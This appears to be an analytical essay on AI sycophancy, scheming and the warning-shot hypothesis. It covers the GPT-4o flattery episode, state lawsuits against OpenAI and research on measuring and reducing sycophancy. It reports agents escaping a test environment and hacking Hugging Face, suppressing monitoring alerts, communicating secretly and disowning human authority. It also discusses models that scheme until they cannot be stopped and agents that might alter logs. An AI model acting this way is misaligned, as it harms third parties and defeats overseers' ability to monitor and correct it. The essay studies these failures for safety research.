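The second part of Christiano's essay describes a different danger, which researchers now often call scheming. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well leads people to trust and deploy it. It would behave as intended until people could no longer stop it, and then abandon its instructions. Christiano expects this failure to be sudden, unlike the slow decline in the first part.

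GPT-4o's flattery gives little reason to think the model had a hidden aim. A reward for replies that people like is enough to explain it, and evidence that learned flattery spreads to deception is limited. A model with a hidden aim might not flatter at all if it could tell that its testers disliked flattery. The GPT-4o update could pass OpenAI's launch tests without deception because none of them measured sycophancy.

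GPT-4o's failure to resist its withdrawal is equally weak evidence that scheming won't occur. The model had no obvious way to stop OpenAI from replacing it, and a scheming system in that position would have reason to wait.

Christiano doesn't clearly distinguish a system that pursues a bad proxy from one that has stopped pursuing the proxy at all, but the two problems need different remedies. If a company is optimizing the wrong measure, a better measure helps, as a test for sycophancy would have helped OpenAI in April 2025. If a system behaves well in order to pass tests, a better test may only teach it what to imitate. A developer could remove all flattery from its chatbot and still not know whether the model was scheming.

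## Whether chatbot harms worked as a warning

A warning shot is a limited harm that reveals a larger danger early and clearly enough to change what people do. According to the warning-shot hypothesis, smaller failures will alert developers, the public and governments in time to prevent larger ones. A visible failure such as flattery could serve as a warning shot if it led developers and governments to prepare for hidden dangers. The chatbot harms that became public after April 2025 are an early test of the hypothesis. Less than 15 months later, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers.

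### Hopes for warnings, and doubts

OpenAI's leaders have defended a version of the hypothesis. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that wide access to AI lets more of the world help build "resilience", society's ability to anticipate disruptions and recover from them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison assumes that lessons from today's AI will apply to later systems, as a seat belt that works in this year's car will work in next year's. But a test for flattery may reveal little about a system that acts on its own.

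Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, doubted that any warning would be clear enough. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only three of eight. The students apparently took one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

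A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no such signal before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He was writing about the approach of advanced AI rather than harm from existing products, but a warning shot would have to overcome the same hesitation.

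Cotra raised a different doubt in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She argued that if developers penalize every early sign of misbehaviour, training may favour models that wait to misbehave until nobody can stop them. Developers' response to one warning could then prevent later warnings.

Political scientists have studied similar questions about disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event whose harm is concentrated in one place or community, and which policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits this description, and the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later, after a long deadlock. Other disasters have drawn attention but led to little reform, often because no organized group was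 pressing for it. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often have a favoured solution ready and attach it to whatever problem is in the news. A quick response to a crisis can therefore suit an older problem better than the new one.

For a warning to work, four conditions have to hold, and each can fail separately:

- People who can act notice the harm.
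- They trace it to the right cause.
- Their response addresses that cause.
- The lesson carries over to more capable systems.

### Which harms people noticed

OpenAI's launch tests missed the crudest flattery in the April 2025 update, but users noticed it within days. Reports of more serious harm took longer to reach officials. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes their claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The best-documented internal warning, from testers about HH, was milder.

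In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Replika and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the attorneys general cited at least six deaths that allegedly involved chatbots. Most of the country's attorneys general therefore knew about the problem within eight months of the update.

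Less dramatic effects mostly escaped notice. Cheng and colleagues had to compare groups in an experiment to find that flattery makes people surer they are in the right. And if Goedecke is right that people noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was clumsy, the public may not notice flattery from a more skilful system.

### How each group explained the harms

People who noticed the harms disagreed about the cause, and their explanations point to different remedies.

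| Who | What they mainly blamed | What would fix it, on that view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on the April 2025 update | Flattery caused by a mix of training changes | Better rewards and a test for sycophancy |
| OpenAI, on users in distress | Poor replies to people with possible mental illness | Better replies, with advice from clinicians |
| Legislators in California and New York | Unclear labelling and unsafe conversations, particularly about suicide | Notices and suicide protocols |
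| State attorneys general | Deceptive safety claims and a design that hooks users, especially children | Penalties, warnings and limits for minors |
| Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the New York Times | A company that put usage figures ahead of its testers' doubts | Different priorities at launch |
| Safety researchers who call it misalignment | Training that rewards a proxy | Changes to what training rewards |

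Several of these explanations can be true at once. A chatbot may learn flattery from its rewards, reach the public because managers trusted usage figures, and do the most damage to someone who is already ill. But the explanation people choose affects which part of the problem gets attention. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* presented the December letter about sycophancy as part of a child safety campaign. Parents would find that description easier to understand, but it leaves out the adults whom chatbots also flattered.

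Some officials came close to the researchers' account. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a press release in which Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, blamed "a trained tendency toward agreement" for overwhelming ChatGPT's safeguards. But in the same sentence, she accused OpenAI of engineering the product to maximize compulsive use by minors. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, her complaint calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and alleges that its design maximizes the time people spend on it. Florida's complaint, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, likewise alleges that ChatGPT was designed to keep users hooked "by any means, regardless of the truth".

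These accusations don't distinguish between flattery that OpenAI planned and flattery that was a side effect of training on user approval. A large enough penalty might make OpenAI drop a plan, but the side effect could return in a later model without anyone wanting it. OpenAI's disclosures about the April 2025 update fit a side effect better, although the update, known internally as HH, reportedly won its A/B test partly because users came back more often.

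The lawsuits also group failures that have different causes. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who alleged that ChatGPT had aided mass shooters, coached people on suicide, worsened psychological symptoms and made minors addicted. Flattery could contribute to several of these harms. But a chatbot that gives a gunman practical advice about weapons has failed to refuse a dangerous request, and wrong medical advice can be a factual error. A model with no flattery could still have both problems.

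Others think observers read too much into these cases. If the GPT-4o update was only a lapse in quality control, as DeepLearning.AI's report held, it was no more a warning about advanced AI than any other faulty release. The counts of users in crisis are also weak evidence, because they include people who would have been ill without a chatbot. Lifland's objection to Altman's example of social media feeds applies to flattering chatbots too, since people who learn about misalignment from them may underestimate the danger from superintelligence.

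### What the responses changed

Developers came closest to addressing the cause. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic trained Claude on conversations in which users push for agreement. But OpenAI did not promise to stop training its models on user approval, and within six months it set a target for increasing daily users. The new state laws mostly require notices and crisis procedures.

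OpenAI's most recent change also concerned age and content. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of these protections did not work as intended, according to Arab News. Even if they all worked, they would not protect adults.

Kingdon's account helps explain this pattern. State attorneys general had spent years suing Meta over harm to teenagers, and in August 2026 they won an $18 billion settlement. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, so the states already had a solution when chatbots became the problem in the news. That solution relies on child protection and consumer fraud claims, which do not depend on how a company trains its models.

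New federal legislation might have suited chatbots better, but few bills were advancing in Congress. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) quotes Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach as saying that members had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject and that the vast majority had not received even a committee vote. Kobach was defending his decision to sue, so he had reason to stress the delay. Still, state officials who wanted to act quickly had to rely mainly on laws written for other products.

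### The faster reaction to runaway agents

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Investigators later found other cases, some involving other developers' models. These incidents drew a much faster reaction than chatbot flattery had.

| | Flattering chatbots | Runaway agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public starting point | OpenAI begins withdrawing the GPT-4o update, April 28, 2025 | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack, July 21, 2026 |
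| Joint letter from attorneys general | December 2025, more than seven months later | Early August 2026, about two weeks later |
| First state lawsuit | June 2026, 13 months later | October 2026, 12 weeks later |
| OpenAI's plans afterwards | A target for more daily users | Slower development of its most advanced models |

The attack fits Birkland's description of a focusing event better than the chatbot harms do. It was sudden and had a named victim, and OpenAI confirmed what had happened. The chatbot harms were spread over many private conversations, and in each case people could dispute whether the chatbot was responsible. Hacking is also a familiar crime, while flattering a customer is generally legal.

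The two reactions were connected, however. Bird's office joined the December 2025 letter about chatbots. It then led 15 states in demanding answers about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The earlier work on chatbots may have made the second coalition easier to form, though the attack was serious enough that the states might have responded as quickly without that work.

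OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping "misaligned behavior". It does not seem to have used the term "warning shot" for chatbot flattery. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* links to a story in which a co-founder of Google DeepMind also calls hacks by AI agents "early warning shots".

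Officials also began to speak more openly about extreme risks. Idaho's lawsuit refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*, Texas opened its complaint with Altman's old remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, because elected officials from both parties no longer seem to fear looking foolish when they raise the subject. But a warning is useful only if people know what to do about it, and they disagree about that.

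They also disagree about the cause of the attack, but the positions are reversed from the argument over chatbots. Critics described chatbot flattery as misalignment, while others saw an ordinary defect. After the attack, OpenAI itself spoke of misalignment. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem and that California's lawsuit seemed to single out his company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* had already dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

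Each explanation suits the party that gives it. OpenAI looks less careless if misalignment is an unsolved problem throughout the industry, and California has a simpler case if the attack was ordinary negligence. Both explanations may be right. The state alleges that OpenAI's models deceive people and take destructive actions to complete their tasks, and that OpenAI knew this when it tested them in an environment with weak defences. Four nonprofit groups have treated misalignment as an industry-wide problem, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

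There is little sign that the chatbot episode had prepared OpenAI for this. After April 2025, the company promised that problems such as deception could block a launch, but these agents were still in testing, so a launch check came too late to stop them. According to the letter from the 15 states, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in released products (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A broader lesson from HH was to take early signs of trouble seriously. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. If that is true, the company had not applied this lesson outside its chatbot launches.

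The warning from the agents may not have been enough either. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's slowdown, or the voluntary safety pact it signed in September, made development safer. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and the company's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If supervision keeps getting harder, developers will be less likely to notice the next warning.

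### Flattery and runaway agents in the same lawsuits

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 complained of both flattery and runaway agents. Kansas, for instance, described agents that developed secret ways to communicate and wrote themselves instructions saying they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". The complaints would be good evidence that the lesson from flattery had carried over to agents if the states had traced both problems to how OpenAI trains its models.

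The states attribute both flattery and hacking to OpenAI's priorities rather than to training. They argue that the company promised safety, knew of dangers and released models too quickly because it wanted to win a race. Idaho adds that these promises led people to trust ChatGPT more, which increased engagement and revenue. California makes much the same argument about agents alone, so the argument does not depend on flattery.

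The legal structure suggests a simpler explanation for why the states mention agents. Any serious failure helps a state show that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, so a lawyer would include the agents whether or not they had anything in common with flattery. Iowa put its complaint about agent testing in a separate count. The eight states also share lawyers, so the fact that they all mention agents reflects one legal strategy more than eight separate judgements.

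The remedies are also mostly separate. For chatbots, the states want clearer warnings and changes for young users. For agents, Arkansas asked the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget. Neither remedy would change what OpenAI rewards in training.

Geo News and The News International report a more ambitious demand, that OpenAI not develop models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Neither outlet names the state behind the request or quotes it, so its exact terms are uncertain. By contrast, the halt to testing in Arkansas's wording could end once the test environments were secure, even if the models' goals had not changed.

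If the reports are accurate, at least one state has asked a court to enforce alignment itself. A judge would have to decide what evidence of alignment is enough and whose values count, which people already dispute about engagement-optimized chatbots. No accepted test can guarantee that a self-improving system is aligned, so a court order could work as a ban. If the judge accepted OpenAI's own assurances, the order might change little.

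The October lawsuits look more like a combination of grievances than an attempt to apply a lesson about training from chatbots to agents. The states had learned to distrust OpenAI's safety promises, which is useful and may lead them to demand outside checks on future models. To connect the chatbot and agent failures technically, they would have to ask how OpenAI rewards both systems and whether both learned to raise a score in ways nobody wanted. New York served a 42-state subpoena about engagement and sycophancy in June 2026, but that was a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

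## What alignment researchers can test on deployed chatbots

Researchers can study what training on approval does without forcing companies to hand over internal records, although those records would help. Williams and colleagues had to invent users who rewarded bad advice for their laboratory study. A deployed chatbot has real users and a reward that its developer chose for a commercial product. It also changes from version to version, so researchers can compare changes in its training with changes in its replies. Many people use it for months, long enough for some of its advice to turn out well or badly.

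Outsiders can't get most of this evidence. They can question a chatbot, but only the company knows how it weights its rewards and what its A/B tests found. Georgetown Law also listed things companies had not explained, such as whether they check training data for examples that reward agreement and which independent groups can test a model before release. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that even the company may lack data on long-term outcomes.

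### What a sycophancy score measures

A measure of sycophancy should not rise merely because a chatbot is tactful. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that popular tests fail this requirement. They distinguish deference, changing a judgement to suit the user, from receptiveness, showing a willingness to engage with a view one doesn't share. Earlier psychological research links receptive language to greater persuasiveness and less conflict in disagreements.

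Suppose a user likes a poem that the chatbot would judge to be bad. In one of the paper's examples, the reply begins "I can understand why you like the poem" and then says that the poem has important flaws. The chatbot hasn't changed its judgment, but a grader looking for validation may treat the opening as sycophantic, so the reply could score as more sycophantic than a blunt statement that the poem is bad. A company that trained against such a score could make its chatbot ruder without making it more honest.

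Isley and colleagues studied replies to r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the top comment blamed the poster. They scored the replies on four signs of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. Among replies that also blamed the poster, the total score had a correlation of 0.64 with receptiveness. They also had a language model rewrite the human comments in a more receptive style. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as much more sycophantic.

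In another experiment, 200 people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For chatbots' replies, which were already more receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. These ratings are a form of approval, so they can't prove that receptive criticism serves people better. The participants were also judging advice to someone else. But the verdict was the same in both versions, so they preferred the receptive version for some reason other than being told what they wanted to hear.

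A better test of deference presents the same conflict twice, once in the user's words and once in a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective makes no difference on average, and a higher score means the model is more lenient when the user tells the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The three newer models showed almost no deference of this kind, though they might still defer under other pressures, such as repeated objections.

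Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, also measured changes in judgement instead of tone. They counted how often 17 models reversed their first answer to an everyday question to match the user's stated preference. The rates ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models reversed their answers less often. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of twelve models in which several components of sycophancy increased with capability. The apparent relationship between capability and sycophancy may therefore depend on the test.

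Tests for sycophancy often leave out users' own judgements. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five common approaches to measuring it, including asking a model "Are you sure?" and having a second model grade the replies. None of the evaluations they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. They suggest that researchers who don't ask people should use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias". Later experiments did ask people, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a validated set of rating items for doing so. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often mistake flattery for objective advice, so users' judgements can't replace the other tests.

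### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy for the delay between advice and its consequences. If people rate a chatbot as soon as a conversation ends, it can earn a high rating by raising their hopes. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated outcome first. In the main experiment, training worked like this:

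1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
2. The customer buys one or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares two such episodes, and training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the better one.

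Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

The team scored each decision by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. With ordinary training, satisfaction kept rising while value to the customer fell below zero.

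The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one led people to make much worse decisions. This supports the central claim about approval, but the participants shopped for products that met assigned requirements and saw answers generated in advance, and the chatbots used small models.

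It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. But if someone asks whether to leave a marriage, the simulator has to guess how each choice would turn out, and it may share the chatbot's biases about the user's story. On a sycophancy benchmark unrelated to shopping, RLHS improved the score only from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better), while ordinary training worsened it to 0.700.

### Considering the people who aren't in the chat

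In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that models flatter users partly because training ignores everyone but the user. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews. The model being trained drafts ten replies. A frozen copy of it lists people the decision would affect, such as researchers whose papers are under review, and judges whether each of them and the user could accept each reply. Training then favours the replies judged acceptable to everyone over the rest. The method needs no human labels or stronger model.

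| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from how often humans endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated intent to cause harm: model endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Forum blamed the poster: model does not | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Both sides describe the same conflict: model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The first two rows count only replies that clearly endorsed or criticized the action, so they could miss a model that avoided taking sides. But the trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took a side on 86% of the harmful statements, up from 16%. A version trained to stay neutral almost never took a side but still validated users, telling one who admitted cheating on a girlfriend that their feelings were valid.

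The main side effect was that the trained model judged the forum posts more harshly, blaming more people whom the forum had cleared. The forum's verdict is also a poor standard of truth. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, participants cleared the poster 27% of the time even when both the top comment and a chatbot had blamed the poster. Some of the remaining 34.1% may therefore be reasonable disagreement, and pushing that figure to zero could make the model needlessly harsh. Because the training study simulated the affected people and recruited no new participants, it shows that the advice changed but not that anyone benefited.

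### Warning users instead of changing the model

A simpler remedy is to tell users about the flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. Each person was randomly assigned to see one of the following: no label, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement about harm to relationships and well-being. Any label stayed on screen throughout the chat.

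The AI notice, which resembles what some new laws require, had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings reduced trust, perceived objectivity and intention to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label reliably made people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

The warnings may still have had a small benefit. The team had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and for the stronger warnings, the 95% confidence intervals included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in how much people felt they were in the right. Everyone in the study used the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show what share of its influence such a reduction would remove. But approval fell without a reliable change in the advice's influence, which makes approval a doubtful measure of whether a remedy works.

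### Auditing the reward

Researchers can examine the reward model used to train a chatbot without waiting for the chatbot to misbehave. In one method, described in *RewardExplainer* (2026), auditors collect pairs of replies and generate possible reasons for the reward model's choice in each pair. They keep a reason only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and its scores changed as predicted when they edited the replies in both directions. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a related test of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting.

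These audits can find places where a reward model's scores differ from human preferences, but they treat those preferences as the correct answer. If raters prefer flattery and the reward model scores it highly, the audit will find no error. An audit for flattery would have to compare the scores with something else, such as whether the advice was sound.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in conversations with higher stakes, the lean toward agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF crowdworkers. An auditor who checked only the overall figure would miss both changes.

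Removing one bias can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized long answers while training a small Llama model. The model's answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. The team proved that no score on a fixed set of examples can distinguish a real fix from this kind of substitution, because training moves the model toward replies that the set may not represent. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on such fixes reported enough evidence to rule substitution out.

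They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward, then checking the new replies for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Isley and colleagues saw a similar side effect without any training. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner, the score was 0.48.

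An audit of the whole training process produced the strongest evidence against blaming approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training, the stage that teaches a model which of two replies is better, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3:

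| Test of OLMo 3 | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even in this model, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The largest later increase was in sycophancy about opinions, and it came after a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Part of the earlier increase in social sycophancy may be receptiveness, because it was measured with the test that Isley and colleagues criticize.

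The result weakens the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from people's preferences. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a commercial reward for hearts or thumbs, because these models learned from prepared pairs of replies. Fine-tuning on examples written by existing chatbots might also pass on flattery that approval had reinforced in them. Researchers can trace such a chain in open models in ways they can't in a closed product. If they have a model from before and after fine-tuning, they can also compare the two versions' next-word predictions. *Diff Mining* (2026) used this method to uncover biases that trainers had planted and hidden in a model.

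### A study that could test the main claim

The most direct test would randomize the weight on an approval reward. Meta nearly ran it when Han and colleagues assigned users to versions with three different weights on heart reactions, but they did not report how those users fared later. A full study could work like this:

1. Train several versions from the same starting model, changing only the weight on approval. Repeat the training a few times at each weight, so that one odd run can't decide the result.
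2. Randomly assign consenting adults to a version for several months.
3. Record thumbs ratings immediately, and measure deference and receptiveness separately.
4. Ask users after one, three and six months about regret, progress towards goals they set at the start, and their relationships. Include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since the flattered users may be the ones who stay.

Where possible, researchers should also check facts, such as whether a business survived or a user got the medical care they needed. Otherwise the study would mostly compare early approval with later approval.

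The closest precedent is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when conversations ended, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

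That trial shows that a long randomized study is feasible and that first impressions can mislead. But it changed the chatbot's behaviour directly, so it doesn't show what an approval reward would produce. Appeal was highest at a moderate setting, which is a reason to test more than two weights.

A study needs about 15.7/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,570 people per group. If 11% dropped out, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a study with one group for each of three weights would need to recruit about 5,300 people. A six-month study would probably lose a larger share. Even 5,300 people would be far too few to detect an effect on psychosis.

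The researchers should commit to an interpretation before they see the results:

| As the weight increases, immediate approval | Later outcomes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Get worse | Supports the claim |
| Rises | Improve, then get worse | Supports over-optimization; a little approval training helps |
| Rises | Stay level or improve | Counts against the claim |
| Does not rise | Any | The training failed to create a fair test |

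The third result would be strong evidence only if the study could rule out a harm large enough to matter, such as 0.1 standard deviations. If outcomes got worse while deference stayed the same, approval training would be harmful for some reason other than sycophancy.

Giving people a chatbot that researchers suspect is bad for them is ethically awkward. Researchers could use the current product as the highest setting and only reduce the weight from there, so that nobody gets more flattery than they would have anyway. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring. This study would also need independent monitors with the power to stop it, and protection for partners and relatives who don't know that users are discussing them.

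Asking for consent could affect the results, since the warning-label experiment suggests that telling people about possible flattery lowers their ratings. Every group should therefore receive the same explanation, and participants should not know which version they have. Researchers would probably exclude children and people in crisis, who may be the users flattery harms most, so a reassuring result would not apply to them.

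### What could carry over to agents

The shoppers in the RLHS experiment could not see the products' features, so they rewarded the chatbot for what it told them. A manager who receives a report from a coding agent may be in the same position. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 suggesting that RLHF can teach an assistant to deceive when the people giving feedback can't fully observe what it does.

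Delayed feedback is therefore the most promising lesson for agents. A company could rate an agent's code after it has run for a month, instead of when the agent reports that it works. But RLHS depends on the chatbot being unable to influence evidence of the outcome. An agent with access to test results or logs might change them, just as OpenAI's agents could reportedly suppress monitoring alerts. The company would have to keep these records out of the agent's reach. Delayed feedback also doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible or the damage stays hidden.

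The warning about substituted biases should also apply to agents, because it concerns optimization in general. A developer who penalizes an agent for one bad habit should rerun the old test and also check the retrained agent for new bad habits. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues covers only single replies, though, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more places for a new fault to appear.

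Measures of tone and users' feelings are less useful for agents, since a user can be satisfied with work that contains a hidden error. Simulating stakeholders with the agent's own model is a weak safeguard, because an agent that misjudges what people would accept would probably also misjudge what they would veto.

The randomized study would be easier to run on agents than on chatbots. Researchers could give an agent tasks containing faults that the rater doesn't know about, then vary the weight given to the rater's approval. If a higher weight led the agent to earn better ratings and conceal more faults, the lesson from flattering chatbots would apply to agents too. Researchers could count the faults the same day instead of waiting months to learn how users' lives had changed.
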